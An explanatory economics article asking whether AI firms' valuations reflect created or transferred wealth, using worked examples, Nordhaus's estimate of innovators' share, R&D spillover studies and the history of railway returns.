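# AI Wealth in a Few Firms: Is It Created or Transferred?

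## What it means to create or transfer wealth

Economists say that a change in the economy creates wealth when the winners gain more than the losers lose, and transfers wealth when one party's gain matches another's loss. This distinction underlies a dispute over frontier artificial intelligence (AI) companies, which train the most capable AI models, and the firms that make their chips. Anthropic, the frontier AI company that makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Some people regard such a valuation as new wealth, most of which will go to the public. Others regard it as wealth that will be transferred from workers, customers and rival firms to a few owners. The valuation can't settle the dispute, because it measures the profits that investors expect the company's owners to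 receive, and those profits can come from creating wealth or from transferring it.

### Surplus and rent

Surplus is the value people get from a good beyond what it costs to make. *Gains from trade*, a chapter of CORE Econ's free online economics textbook, gives the example of a car maker that can build one more car for $14,400 and sells it for $27,200 to a buyer willing to pay up to $34,000. The sale creates a surplus of $19,600, none of it taken from anyone. The buyer keeps $6,800, the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay, which economists call consumer surplus. The maker keeps the other $12,800. A higher price would have given the maker more of the $19,600 and the buyer less, without changing the total.

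The maker has to cover its fixed costs out of the $12,800 it gains on each car before it makes a profit. The textbook firm sells 32 cars, so it collects $409,600 above the direct cost of building them. It also has $80,000 of fixed costs, which it must pay however few cars it sells, so its profit is $329,600. The gap between the amount collected above direct costs and the profit can be much larger in a business that spends most of its money before the first sale, as a company does when it trains an AI model.

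Economic rent is income above the minimum needed to draw a worker, firm or asset into a given use. A translator who would take a job for $20 an hour and gets $25 earns a rent of $5 an hour. *Mapping modern economic rents*, an article in the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, separates "good" rents, which drive innovation and growth, from "bad" ones, which feed stagnation and inequality. Henrekson and Stenkula (2017), in *The Entrepreneurial Rent*, argue that nobody would start a new venture without the chance of earning a rent from it. Their argument supports allowing some rent but doesn't establish how much.

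### A worked example

Suppose that suppliers translate a million short documents a year at $10 each. They would have accepted as little as $8, which is what the same time and equipment would earn in other work, so they earn a rent of $2 per document. Then a newcomer enters with a method that costs $4 per document in total, charges $9, and takes the whole market.

Each year the newcomer gains $5 million, and users gain $1 million because they pay $9 instead of $10. The old suppliers lose $10 million of sales, but their time and equipment are now free for other work that pays $8 million, so they lose only the $2 million of economic rent. Subtracting that loss from the $6 million of gains leaves $4 million of new wealth.

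The same number can be calculated without using the service's price. Each unit used to take up $8 worth of people's time and equipment, and now it takes up $4 worth. Saving $4 on each of a million units comes to $4 million.

The newcomer's profit is larger than the wealth it created, and the accounts always fit together in the same way:

newcomer's profit = net creation + others' losses − others' gains

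Here that is $5 million = $4 million + $2 million − $1 million. The equation rearranges the definition of net creation, so it holds for any firm. Profit therefore overstates the new wealth when other people lose more than they gain, and understates it when they gain more than they lose. The old suppliers had been earning a rent of $2 on each unit, of which $1 went to users through the lower price and $1 went to the newcomer. The remaining $4 of the newcomer's margin is the cost saving, so a fifth of its profit is a transfer and four fifths is new wealth.

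Suppose instead that a newcomer has no better method. Its cost is the same $8, and it wins the million customers at the old $10 price because its name is catchier. It earns $2 million a year and the old suppliers lose $2 million. The change is zero-sum, meaning that gains equal losses, and the newcomer's profit comes entirely from business stealing, which is taking customers from rivals without serving people better or more cheaply. If the newcomer also has to spend $1 million a year on advertising to win those customers, its profit falls to $1 million, the old suppliers still lose $2 million, and the change is negative-sum. The newcomer's books would show a profit in both cases. Henrekson and Stenkula point out that one school of economics reserves the term "rent seeking" for negative-sum efforts, which by definition leave society poorer.

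A spillover is a benefit from one firm's innovation that goes to others who did not pay for it. Spillovers, by contrast, can make net creation larger than the innovator's profit. If firms in an unrelated industry learn from the newcomer's method and save $3 million a year, net creation in the first example rises from $4 million to $7 million, while the newcomer's profit stays at $5 million. Spillovers should be largest for a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity and computing did.

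In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) used changes in research tax incentives to estimate the causal effects of research by American firms. They found that spillovers outweighed business stealing, and that research returned to society at least twice what it returned to the firm that paid for it. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) used data up to 2015 and estimated the ratio of social to private returns at about four, up from three. These figures are averages across all kinds of corporate research, and the ratio for a particular firm or industry may be very different.

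### When competition cuts the price

If rivals copy the new method and push the price down to $5, the newcomers together earn $1 a unit, or $1 million, four fifths less than before. Users gain $5 million a year compared with the old $10 price. The old suppliers lose the same $2 million as before, so the net gain is still $4 million.

An attentive reader may have wondered why the old suppliers did not fight back, since at $9 they could still have covered their $8. If they had, the newcomer would have needed to go just under $8 to be rid of them. That changes the division again, and again leaves the total alone:

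| Price | Newcomers' profit | Users' gain | Old suppliers' loss | New wealth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $5 million | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Just under $8 | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| $5 | $1 million | $5 million | $2 million | $4 million |

Appropriability is the share of an innovation's gain that the innovator keeps. At $5 it is 25 percent, or $1 million out of $4 million. At $9 it is 125 percent, because the newcomer keeps the entire gain and also takes some of the old suppliers' rent.

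The fall in price is normal where nothing stops imitation. CORE Econ's *Modelling a dynamic economy* gives the example of cloth in eighteenth-century England. Coal becomes cheap, and a technique that uses more of it now makes 100 metres of cloth for £40, while the common technique costs £50. The first firm to switch sells at the old price and keeps the £10 difference as extra profit. Other firms then switch too, more cloth reaches the market, and the price falls until the extra profit is gone. Firms that keep the old technique can no longer cover their costs and go bankrupt. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this process creative destruction and thought it good on the whole, because the failed firms' workers and machines become available for other uses.

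So far, the $4 has stood for the whole cost of the service. Suppose the newcomer also had to spend $10 million on development before its first sale. At a price of $9, it would earn that back in two years. At $5, it would need ten, even if it kept every customer. Society as a whole would recover the money in two and a half years at either price, because the saving is $4 million a year no matter who receives it. A newcomer that expected the price to fall quickly to $5 might therefore never start, even though the project is well worth doing. This is the main economic case for letting innovators keep a good part of the gain for a while. However, each rival that develops its own version spends another $10 million to achieve a saving that society already has. An open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spares later sellers much of that expense, but for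 the same reason gives its maker less protection from them.

### What a market value measures

A company's market value is its share price times the number of its shares. Whoever buys a share buys a claim on the company's future profits, so the price follows the profits that investors expect the owners to receive, with distant profits counting for less than near ones. In the simplest case, where investors expect the same profit every year for good and want a return of *r* on their money,

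market value = yearly profit ÷ *r*

With *r* at 10 percent, the newcomer that earns $5 million a year is worth $50 million. When competition lowers the price of the service to $5, yearly profits fall to $1 million and the newcomers together are worth $10 million. Market value has fallen by $40 million, but society is no poorer, because users save an extra $4 million a year, which is worth $40 million at the same 10 percent. Market value doesn't include those savings because nobody can buy shares in them.

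The stock market may reflect the losses as poorly as the gains. If the old suppliers are listed companies whose rents went to shareholders, their market value drops by $20 million when the newcomer takes over. The total value of the stock market then rises by $30 million if the service is priced at $9 and falls by $10 million if it is priced at $5, although the new wealth, valued in the same way, is $40 million in both cases. If the old suppliers' rents went to their employees as wages, the market's value includes the newcomer's gain but not the employees' loss. The stock market can therefore boom when little new wealth is created and fall when a lot is.

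Expectations also change faster than the real economy. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading but had lost a good part of that by mid-afternoon. Its models are unlikely to have become less useful in those few hours.

### Three simplifications

The example assumes that a million units sell at any price, but in reality people buy more when prices fall. Suppose the drop to $5 brings in another half million units, for people who would pay $7 on average. Each extra unit costs $4 to make, so it adds $3 of surplus, and the total rises from $4 million to $5.5 million. In this case, competition increases the total gain as well as changing who gets it. A high price prevents some of the possible gain. The textbook's car maker sells 32 cars at $27,200, although 64 people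 would pay at least the $14,400 that a car costs to build. The missing sales would have added $204,800 of surplus, a quarter of the possible total. Economists call this loss the deadweight loss, and it is the standard objection to a firm that can set its price without fear of rivals.

A more worrying simplification is that the old suppliers immediately find other work worth $8 a unit. Displaced workers often find worse jobs, or take time to find one. If the old suppliers can earn only $6 elsewhere, they lose $4 million a year and the new wealth shrinks to $2 million. If they can earn only $3, they lose $7 million against gains of $6 million, so society is $1 million a year poorer even though the newcomer's profit is unchanged. The break-even point is $4, the newcomer's own cost. Total wealth grows as long as the displaced people and equipment can earn more elsewhere than the new method costs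 to run. A small trade can usually meet that condition, because the rest of the economy has room for its workers. If many trades are displaced at once, they may not meet it, because all their workers would be looking for the same few jobs.

The sums also count every dollar equally. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, which is why CORE Econ warns that adding up money gains is a poor guide to overall welfare. If a dollar lost by an old supplier counts as much as three dollars gained by the newcomer's owners or by users, the $2 million in losses counts as $6 million and cancels the gains. Choosing that weight is a moral judgment that economists have no agreed way to make, so people who accept every figure in the example can still disagree about whether the change was for the better.

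### Growth, losers and shares

Much of the disagreement about new technology comes from confusing three questions: whether the total grows, whether anyone loses, and whether the gains are spread evenly. In the service example at $9, the total grows by $4 million, the old suppliers lose, and the newcomer takes $5 million of the $6 million in gains. When competition lowers the price to $5, users take $5 million of the gains instead, which spreads them much more evenly, but the old suppliers lose just as much. At both prices, the newcomer's arrival is more than a transfer because the total grows, but it isn't good for everybody because the old suppliers lose.

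If the winners paid the old suppliers $2 million a year, nobody would be worse off and $4 million would remain. With that payment, the newcomer's arrival would be a Pareto improvement, a change that helps someone and harms no one. But the market alone doesn't produce the payment. It takes a tax, a severance deal or some other arrangement. The $4 million counts as new wealth whether or not the winners pay.

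Whether total wealth grows, whether anyone loses, and who receives the gains are separate questions. A firm might invent something new that displaces nobody and charge nearly all that buyers would pay for it. Total wealth then grows and no one loses, but almost all the gain goes to one owner. A burglar who robs a millionaire makes wealth more equal without adding to it. CORE Econ's *Gains from trade in competitive equilibrium* stresses that efficiency and fairness are separate tests of an outcome. An outcome fails even the efficiency test if a trade harms people outside it, such as neighbors who put up with a bakery's smoke.

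*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) measures how far people believe that one group's gain is another's loss. Between 2020 and 2023, about 20,400 US residents were asked how far they agreed with four statements: that gains for one ethnic group, for non-citizens, for one country in trade and for one income class come at the expense of others. The answers were correlated and were combined into an index from 0 to 1, on which the average was 0.51. Younger, Black and lower-income people scored higher, and Democrats scored somewhat higher than Republicans, though the parties overlapped heavily. High scorers favored more redistribution and also tighter immigration rules. People whose families had risen in the world or had immigrated recently scored lower, and those who reported enslaved ancestors scored higher. In a separate survey covering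 72 countries, people who had grown up during faster economic growth were less inclined to think that the rich get rich at others' expense. These correlations show who believes that the world is zero-sum, not whether any given market is. In the American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), Sahil Chinoy, one of the four economists behind the study, asked for "a bit more empathy" toward the belief, since people have reasons for it in their own and their families' past. The survey's wording also limits what the answers show. A person can agree that one class usually grows wealthier at the expense of others without believing that total wealth is fixed, since in the service example somebody loses even though the total grows by $4 million a year.

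## How much of the gain American innovators kept, 1948 to 2001

In the translation example, the newcomer kept between 25 and 125 percent of the gain, depending on the price. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators outside farming kept about 2.2 percent of the gain from their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the rest through lower prices. His much-quoted estimate comes from a short model, a simple regression and one number that he had to assume.

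### The model

Nordhaus starts with an industry in which competition holds the price down to the cost of production. An innovation then cuts that cost from C₀ to C₁. The innovator can keep only a fraction α of the saving, so it charges

price = C₁ + α × (C₀ − C₁)

In the translation example, the cost fell from $8 to $4. With α at 25 percent the price would be $5, and with α at 7 percent it would be $4.28.

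The innovator's fraction of the saving shrinks as patents run out, rivals copy the method or find a way around it, and better products arrive. In the model, it shrinks at a steady rate λ, so θ years after the innovation the innovator keeps αe^(−λθ) of the saving. If α is 7 percent and λ is 20 percent a year, the innovator keeps 2.6 percent of the saving after five years and 0.9 percent after ten.

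A real industry has a stream of innovations. Let h be the yearly growth of productivity, so that costs fall by about h each year. At any moment innovators earn a fraction α of the newest saving and a smaller fraction of each older one. The older savings were slightly larger compared with today's cost, because costs were higher then, and the factor e^(hθ) allows for this. Adding up all past innovations, from θ = 0 to infinity, gives the profit margin:

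margin = ∫ αe^(−λθ) × he^(hθ) dθ = αh ÷ (λ − h)

The formula works as long as λ is larger than h, meaning that old advantages fade faster than costs fall. With α at 7 percent, λ at 20 percent and productivity growing at 1.3 percent a year, about the average in Nordhaus's data, the margin is half a percent, so a business with $100 of costs would earn 50 cents from its innovations.

Nordhaus calls this income Schumpeterian profit, after the economist who wrote about creative destruction. It includes only what innovators earn above the normal risk-adjusted return on their investment in innovation.

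### Estimating α

Nobody can observe α directly, so Nordhaus inferred it from government statistics on American business, excluding farms because land makes up so much of their capital. For each year he divided the income of property owners by total costs, then checked whether that ratio was higher when productivity grew faster. In one version, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with a ratio 0.39 percentage points higher. When h is small next to λ, the model's margin is close to αh ÷ λ, so α is roughly 0.39 × λ, or 7.8 percent if λ is 20 percent.

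He ran the regression eight ways, using yearly figures or ten-year averages, a straight line or the model's curve, and levels or changes. The estimates of α ranged from 5.9 to 10.4 percent, and he took 7 percent as his central figure. Measuring productivity as output per hour gave much the same result.

He could not estimate λ from the same data. When he tried a version of the model that followed profits from year to year, he got negative decay rates and widely varying values of α. He attributed this to the business cycle, which raises productivity and profits together even without innovation. The cycle could also have inflated his yearly estimates of α, but the ten-year averages, which smooth out most of its effect, gave higher values. For λ he instead used evidence from patent renewals, which suggested about 20 percent a year. Other researchers had estimated that research loses 10 to 25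 percent of its value each year.

### From 7 percent to about 2 percent

Innovators start with 7 percent of the saving but lose most of that share within a few years, while society continues to benefit. Nordhaus estimated innovators' share of the total gain by comparing the present value of what they keep with that of society's savings. He assumed 3 percent annual economic growth and a 10 percent discount rate.

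Take an innovation that saves $1 in its first year. The saving grows with the economy, so to society it is worth

1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03) = $14.29

The innovator's part also grows with the economy, but it shrinks by 20 percent a year through imitation, so it is worth

0.07 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20 − 0.03) = $0.26

The innovator therefore keeps 1.8 percent of the gain. Nordhaus got 2.2 percent from the same inputs but did not print his formula, and his other estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. Differences in rounding or timing could explain the gap, which is too small to affect the argument. Protection against imitation matters much more. By the same formula, an innovator that began with half of the saving and lost only 10 percent of its advantage a year would keep 21 percent of the gain.

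Because λ was an assumption, Nordhaus repeated the regressions with other values. The faster the assumed decay, the more the innovator must have kept at the start to earn the profits in the data. The two effects largely offset each other, as the formula shows when applied to the average of his eight estimates:

| Assumed decay per year (λ) | Average estimate of α | Share of the whole gain kept |
|---|---|---|
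| 10% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 12.9% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 17.4% | 2.6% |

A wrong guess about λ would therefore matter less than one might expect. Nordhaus estimated that Schumpeterian profits made up 3.8 percent of all corporate profits from 1948 to 2001 and added only 0.19 percentage points to the yearly return on capital. He thought this helped explain why American companies, despite their inventions and whatever monopoly power they had, had earned only about 5.9 percent a year after tax over the previous four decades, roughly their cost of capital.

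### The boom of the 1990s

In the late 1990s, the shares of computer, software and communications companies rose steeply, and many analysts attributed this to the effect of new technology on profits. Nordhaus used his estimate to check how large that effect could be. He supposed that these industries made up 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy, or $500 billion a year, and that their productivity began to grow by 15 percent a year at no extra cost. That would add about $75 billion of surplus in the first year, with further gains each year after. If the companies kept 90 percent of the gains and lost their advantage slowly, their market value would rise by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise from 1995 to 2000. If they kept 7 percent, it would rise by $410 billion.

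The paper gives the high figure as 90 percent in the main text but as 50 percent in the footnote that lists the assumptions. Scaling $5.8 trillion down in proportion gives about $450 billion from 90 percent and about $810 billion from 50 percent, so 90 percent fits the $410 billion better. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper, also uses 90 percent. With either figure, investors would have needed to expect companies to keep at least seven times the share that Nordhaus found in the historical record.

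He suspected that even 7 percent was too high for these industries. New firms could enter easily, so imitators followed quickly, and information costs a lot to produce but little to copy. Copying the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had once required hiring many scholars and editors, but by 2004 some online encyclopedias were free. The three industries closest to his "new economy" in the official accounts together lost $8 billion in 2000, the year the boom ended in a crash.

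In a revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) blamed the bubble on the fallacy in the title. An alchemist who found a cheap way to turn lead into gold would be wrong to value the secret at today's gold price, because the price would collapse once the method spread. The calculation shows that a technology can be worth trillions of dollars to the public and only a fraction of that to shareholders. It doesn't prove that investors made the alchemist's mistake, because the 15 percent is an assumption and share prices also rise when investors accept lower returns.

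The same holds for the economy as a whole. Nordhaus calculated that if productivity growth rose permanently from 1 to 2 percent a year, the present value of Schumpeterian profits would rise from 4.8 to 10.8 percent of one year's corporate output. Shareholders would get a one-time gain of 6 percent of a year's corporate output, while the economy's output would be 1 percent higher in the first year, about 2 percent higher in the second, and further ahead each year after that.

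### What the 2.2 percent counts

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent includes only the profit that innovators earn on top of a normal return on their investment, and the normal return may be much larger. Suppose that the translation newcomer spent $10 million on development and that its investors require 10 percent a year. It must earn $1 million a year to give them a normal return, and it earns exactly that at a price of $5. This is 25 percent of the $4 million that society saves, but by Nordhaus's definition none of it is Schumpeterian profit, because it all goes to pay for the investment.

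His data also combine all property owners. When a newcomer takes profit from an older company, the total stays the same, and losses on failed innovations reduce it. The 2.2 percent is therefore what owners gained as a group, and a few of them could still have become immensely rich at the expense of others. The figure can't show that one particular fortune is a small share of a large gain.

Nordhaus measured income from property, so his estimate also leaves out pay, and a bonus to the engineer who made a discovery counts as a cost. Including such rewards would raise the innovators' share, though nobody can tell from his data by how much. Price statistics often miss the value of new products, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one and the innovators' share of it smaller. Innovations also cross borders. American firms earn profits on sales abroad, and foreign inventions raise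 American productivity without adding to American profits. Nordhaus could not say which way this skewed the result.

The average covers very different industries. Drug companies appear to capture a substantial part of the value of their new products while the patents last, and sometimes afterwards. Farming has had very fast productivity growth without large profits for farmers or farm equipment makers. Better weather forecasts are free, so the gains go into lower prices. The 2005 revision added estimates for major industries and again concluded that, overall, producers captured a minuscule fraction of the gains.

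The data stop in 2001. Since then the largest technology companies have become far more profitable, and profits have taken a larger share of American corporate income than they did before 1989. The estimate of how much innovators kept may not hold for firms that can serve the whole world with one product.

### Spillovers and business stealing

Nordhaus's method can't show how much of an innovator's profit comes from its rivals. Bloom and colleagues, who found that spillovers outweigh business stealing, designed their study to separate the two. They used the fact that firms can work on similar technologies without selling in the same market. A maker of medical scanners and a maker of cameras may both patent image sensors but never compete for a customer, so research by one should help the other. If two camera makers use different technologies, research by one should mainly hurt the other.

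The economists measured both kinds of closeness for every pair of firms in a sample of 705 listed American companies, using data from the early 1980s to 2001. Two firms were close in technology if they spread their patents over the same technical fields, and close in the market if they spread their sales over the same industries. For each firm, they then added up the research of all other firms twice, first giving more weight to firms closer in technology and then to firms closer in the market. They tested how each total related to the firm's market value, patents, productivity and own research.

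Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis using data on 1,985 firms up to 2015. When research by a firm's technological neighbors was 10 percent higher, the firm's market value was about 3 percent higher and its productivity about 2 percent higher. When research by its market rivals was 10 percent higher, the firm's market value was nearly 1 percent lower, while its productivity hardly changed. Rivals' research lowered the firm's value by taking its customers or pushing down prices.

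A surge in demand could raise research and sales across a whole field at once and look like a spillover. To guard against this, both teams used changes in state and federal tax credits, which alter a firm's research spending for reasons that should have little to do with its neighbors' prospects. In the later study, the estimated link between neighbors' research and a firm's market value fell by two thirds under this test. The link with productivity, on which the estimated return to society depends, became slightly stronger.

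Lucking and colleagues put the yearly return on an extra dollar of research at about 58 percent for society and 14 percent for the firm that paid. Their formulas allow a further split, here for an extra $100 of research:

| Source of the extra yearly output | Gain to the firm | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own higher productivity | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| Business taken from rivals | $10.10 | $0 |
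| Spillovers to other firms | $0 | $54.20 |
| Total | $13.60 | $57.70 |

Nearly three quarters of the firm's own return comes from its rivals, but society's return is still four times as large as the firm's. People who see corporate research mainly as business stealing and people who see it mainly as a public benefit can therefore both find support in this table.

The split depends on an assumption that half of the damage from rivals' research is lost output and the other half is lower prices. The totals also treat all firms as equal in size and in their links to others. They are gross returns, with nothing deducted for knowledge going out of date, so the firm's net return is lower than 14 percent. The method counts gains to other firms but misses any benefit to buyers that doesn't appear in measured output.

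The original study found returns of 55 percent for society and 21 percent for the firm. The later economists attribute the firms' lower return to a smaller estimated effect of a firm's research on its own output. Using one method throughout, they found that both returns were roughly as high in 2015 as in 1985. Spillovers to market value appeared about 50 percent larger between 1995 and 2004, which they attribute to investors' enthusiasm for research-heavy companies during the dot-com boom.

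These averages also hide differences between firms and industries. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research returned less to society, because these firms tend to work in technical niches where few others can use the results. Of the high-technology industries they compared, pharmaceuticals had the strongest business stealing, which they linked to "me-too" drugs that closely resemble an existing treatment. Drug companies may therefore earn part of their high profits by taking customers from one another. Firms also tend to do more research when their market rivals do, which would suggest a wasteful race if spillovers were small. Lucking and colleagues found that this tendency had strengthened since the 1990s.

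### The return on research across the economy

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the return to innovation without tracing benefits from firm to firm. They imagined that the United States stopped all innovation for one year and then resumed the same projects. The country would save a year's spending on research, about 2.7 percent of national income, but would reach every later level of income a year late, leaving it about 1.8 percent poorer in each future year. With a discount rate of 5 percent, this permanent loss is worth 0.018 ÷ 0.05, or 36 percent of a year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar spent.

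National income already nets out the profits that firms take from one another, and total research spending includes failed projects. The weak point is the assumption that research causes all the growth in income per person, so Jones and Summers tested less favorable versions. If the benefits arrive ten years late, the return falls to $8.10 per dollar. If using new ideas also requires new machines and buildings, and those costs count too, the return falls to between $4 and $5.30. Other corrections would raise it, because national income misses most of the value of longer lives and the gains to other countries.

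These are average returns, and an extra dollar might earn less. Jones and Summers did not estimate how much innovators kept, but their figures help explain why Nordhaus's 2.2 percent and the larger shares in other studies can both be right. An investor who earns only a normal return, getting back a dollar's worth of value for each dollar spent, receives 7.5 percent of a $13.30 benefit and 25 percent of a $4 benefit. Nordhaus would record a share of zero in both cases because he counts only extra profit. The share that innovators need to cover their costs may thus be several times the share they earn as extra profit. Governments pay for some of the research, which lowers the share that private innovators need.

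## Who gained from the railways

Railways made transport much cheaper and faster in nineteenth-century Britain and America, and most of the gain went to people who owned no railway shares. Landowners, manufacturers and travelers benefited, but many investors who paid for the track did badly. A few promoters and financiers became enormously rich, partly in ways that made other people poorer.

### Britain's mania of the 1840s

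In 1843, after the first railways succeeded, British investors began buying shares in new ones. Rapley (2025) recounts that share prices doubled within two years and that the number of railway securities on the London Stock Exchange trebled. Then the bubble burst, and late buyers took heavy losses. The new lines were expensive and drew less traffic than their promoters had promised, so companies cut their dividends. British railways remained a mediocre investment long afterwards. The Independent Institute cites research by Brian Mitchell, David Chambers and Nick Crafts, which found that British investors were wise to choose foreign railway securities over British ones between 1870 and 1912.

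A shareholder's loss is not always a loss to the country. If someone bought an existing share for £200 in 1845 and later sold it for £100, the £100 they lost went to the person who sold it to them. Money paid for newly issued shares is different, because the company spends it on rails, land and labor. If £100 of construction brings shareholders only £50 of profit but saves passengers and shippers £80, the shareholders lose £50 and the country gains £30. The country loses only when a line is worth less to everyone together than it cost, as could happen where rival companies built two lines with only enough traffic for one.

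### The cost of doing without railways

In the 1960s, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what American railways were worth in 1890 by calculating how much more the country would have paid to move the same goods without them. Economists call this extra cost the social saving. The $4 million saving in the translation example is the same kind of figure.

Fogel imagined an America without railways that moved its freight by river, canal and wagon. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck 2025) lists the freight rates he used. Moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon, and each transfer between them cost 50 cents a ton. Boats were cheaper than trains, but the railway came closer to the farm. Suppose a farm is 5 miles from a station and 20 miles from a river, and its market is 500 miles away by either route.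 Sending a ton to market costs about $4.81 by wagon and train and $7.57 by wagon and boat. The railway saves $2.76, all of it because the wagon trip is 15 miles shorter.

According to National Review, Fogel concluded that without railways, farming would have paid only within about 40 miles of a navigable waterway, an area that included 76 percent of the farmland of 1890. He counted the lost value of most of the remaining land as part of the cost of doing without railways. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* gives his final estimate of that cost as 5 percent of national output at most, but later economists usually compare their results with his lower figure of 2.7 percent, which he calculated from farm goods. Both figures were surprisingly small because many historians had credited the railways with America's economic rise.

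Fogel thought his method overstated the benefits of the railways, because it assumes that people would have gone on shipping the same goods at the higher cost. In practice they would have shipped less and found other things to do. The method can also count benefits that no company collects. The economic historian Tim Leunig gives the example of leisure travelers who save time they value at $1 billion. They gain as much as if national income had risen by $1 billion, even if they pay nothing for the time and statisticians do not record the gain.

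### Market access and the price of land

One could also try to measure the railways' effect by comparing counties that had them with counties that did not. But by 1890 railways ran almost everywhere, and a new line in one state could help or hurt farmers in another. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with this by calculating each county's "market access". They found the cheapest route by rail, water and wagon between every pair of counties, then added up the population of all the places a county could sell to, giving less weight to places that cost more to reach:

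market access = sum over all other counties of: population ÷ (1 + freight cost ÷ value of the goods)^θ

Freight cost and value are per ton, and θ measures how sharply trade falls as its cost rises. A later study used goods worth $38.70 a ton and a θ of 3.05. With those values, a city of 100,000 people counts as 58,000 for a farm that pays $7.57 to reach it and as 70,000 for one that pays $4.81. The measure can also fall, for example when a railway lets distant sellers take customers from a river town that was once the only supplier for miles around.

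Donaldson and Hornbeck then estimated how much the price of farmland rose where market access improved. Workers and capital can move to wherever they earn most, but land can't, so in their model landowners get the whole gain from a better location. They estimated that without the railways, American farmland in 1890 would have been worth 60 percent less, an annual loss of 3.2 percent of national output. This is close to Fogel's 2.7 percent, although their method was very different.

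### An estimate eight times as large

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, applied the same idea of market access to factories and estimated that the United States would have lost 26.7 percent of its output in 1890 without railways. The difference arises because manufacturers in the census spent, on average, about 80 cents on materials, labor and capital for every dollar of sales. This gap could exist because firms charged high markups or couldn't borrow enough to expand. In either case, a factory that grows by a dollar of sales uses only about 80 cents' worth of inputs, so its growth makes the country richer even if it works no more efficiently than before.

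Railways caused a great deal of such growth. Hornbeck and Rotemberg compared counties between 1860 and 1880 and found that a county whose market access improved by one standard deviation more than another's increased its surplus of revenue over costs by 20 percent more. Nearly all of that came from using more workers and materials. Railway companies may have chosen counties that were about to boom anyway, but the result held when the two economists allowed for local railway construction and relied on changes elsewhere in the network.

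They used a model to estimate the national loss from the county results, and three numbers account for most of it. The average gap between the value and the cost of extra inputs was 0.132 of sales. Without railways, input use would have fallen by 1.11 on a logarithmic scale, or about two thirds. Total sales were 1.6 times national output, because many goods are sold as materials for other goods. Multiplying the three gives 0.234, which corresponds to a loss of 21 percent. The rest of the 26.7 percent loss comes from production moving between counties with larger and smaller gaps.

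Fogel, like Donaldson and Hornbeck, assumed that the gap was zero. If it is, society loses little when a factory closes, because its workers and materials are worth as much elsewhere. With the gap set to zero, Hornbeck and Rotemberg's model also gives no productivity loss, leaving only the fall in land values, which they put at 3.5 percent of output. The three estimates are therefore fairly close on transport and land, but differ in whether they include the surplus from production that would not have taken place without the railways.

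The large figure also depends on how many people would have lived in America. In the main calculation, immigrants stay away until the remaining workers are as well off as they were with railways, which leaves the population 66 percent smaller. Other assumptions give other results:

| US population without railways | Fall in national productivity | Fall in workers' real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 66% lower | 26.7% | none |
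| 51% lower | 20% | 13% |
| 33% lower | 14% | 22% |
| Unchanged | 5.5% | 32.7% |

The last row shows the smallest fall in productivity but by far the worst outcome for workers, who would have crowded onto the land near rivers. The fewer immigrants the railways attracted, the more of the gain went to the workers already there. In the first row, part of the American gain was a transfer from Europe if European factories had similar gaps, because Europe then lost surplus when its workers left. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also assumed that farms had the same gaps as factories. When they dropped that assumption, the loss fell to 16.5 percent, still about six times Fogel's figure.

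### What American investors earned

Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculated that American railways earned $285 million for their shareholders and lenders in 1890, a 3.5 percent return on lines that had cost $8.1 billion. Adding annual gains of $414 million from higher land values and $3.2 billion from higher productivity brings the return to society to 48 percent, and the railways kept 7 percent of the total gain. Without the productivity gain, which the earlier methods leave out, society's return is only 8.6 percent and the railways' share is 41 percent.

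Investors as a group did poorly by either measure. Mortgage lenders at the time charged about 8 percent on average. By Nordhaus's measure, which counts only profit above a normal return, the railways' owners in 1890 kept nothing. The 3.5 percent return may be somewhat too low, because the recorded cost of the lines included inflated construction bills.

Some lines did much better. Fogel estimated that the Union Pacific, which built the eastern part of the first line to the Pacific, returned 11.6 percent a year on its construction cost in the 1870s, and that society earned 29.9 percent. Mercer (1970), in *Rates of Return for Land-Grant Railroads*, criticized both figures. Fogel had counted benefits to producers along the line but not to passengers or to shippers sending goods between regions, and he had left out what the government lost by letting the company defer interest on its loans. Averaging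 returns over one decade also gives a different answer from measuring the return over an investment's whole life. Mercer's own estimate for the Central Pacific, which built the western part, was 12.9 percent a year, excluding income from its free land.

These returns may overstate how well the companies did. The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* argues that the Central Pacific and Union Pacific could make money as regional railways but not as a route across the continent, and that their books were too corrupt to settle the question. The Independent Institute, however, doubts that the capital invested in the transcontinental lines was misplaced, even though the lines eventually went bankrupt, because returns elsewhere were also falling.

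### Where the great fortunes came from

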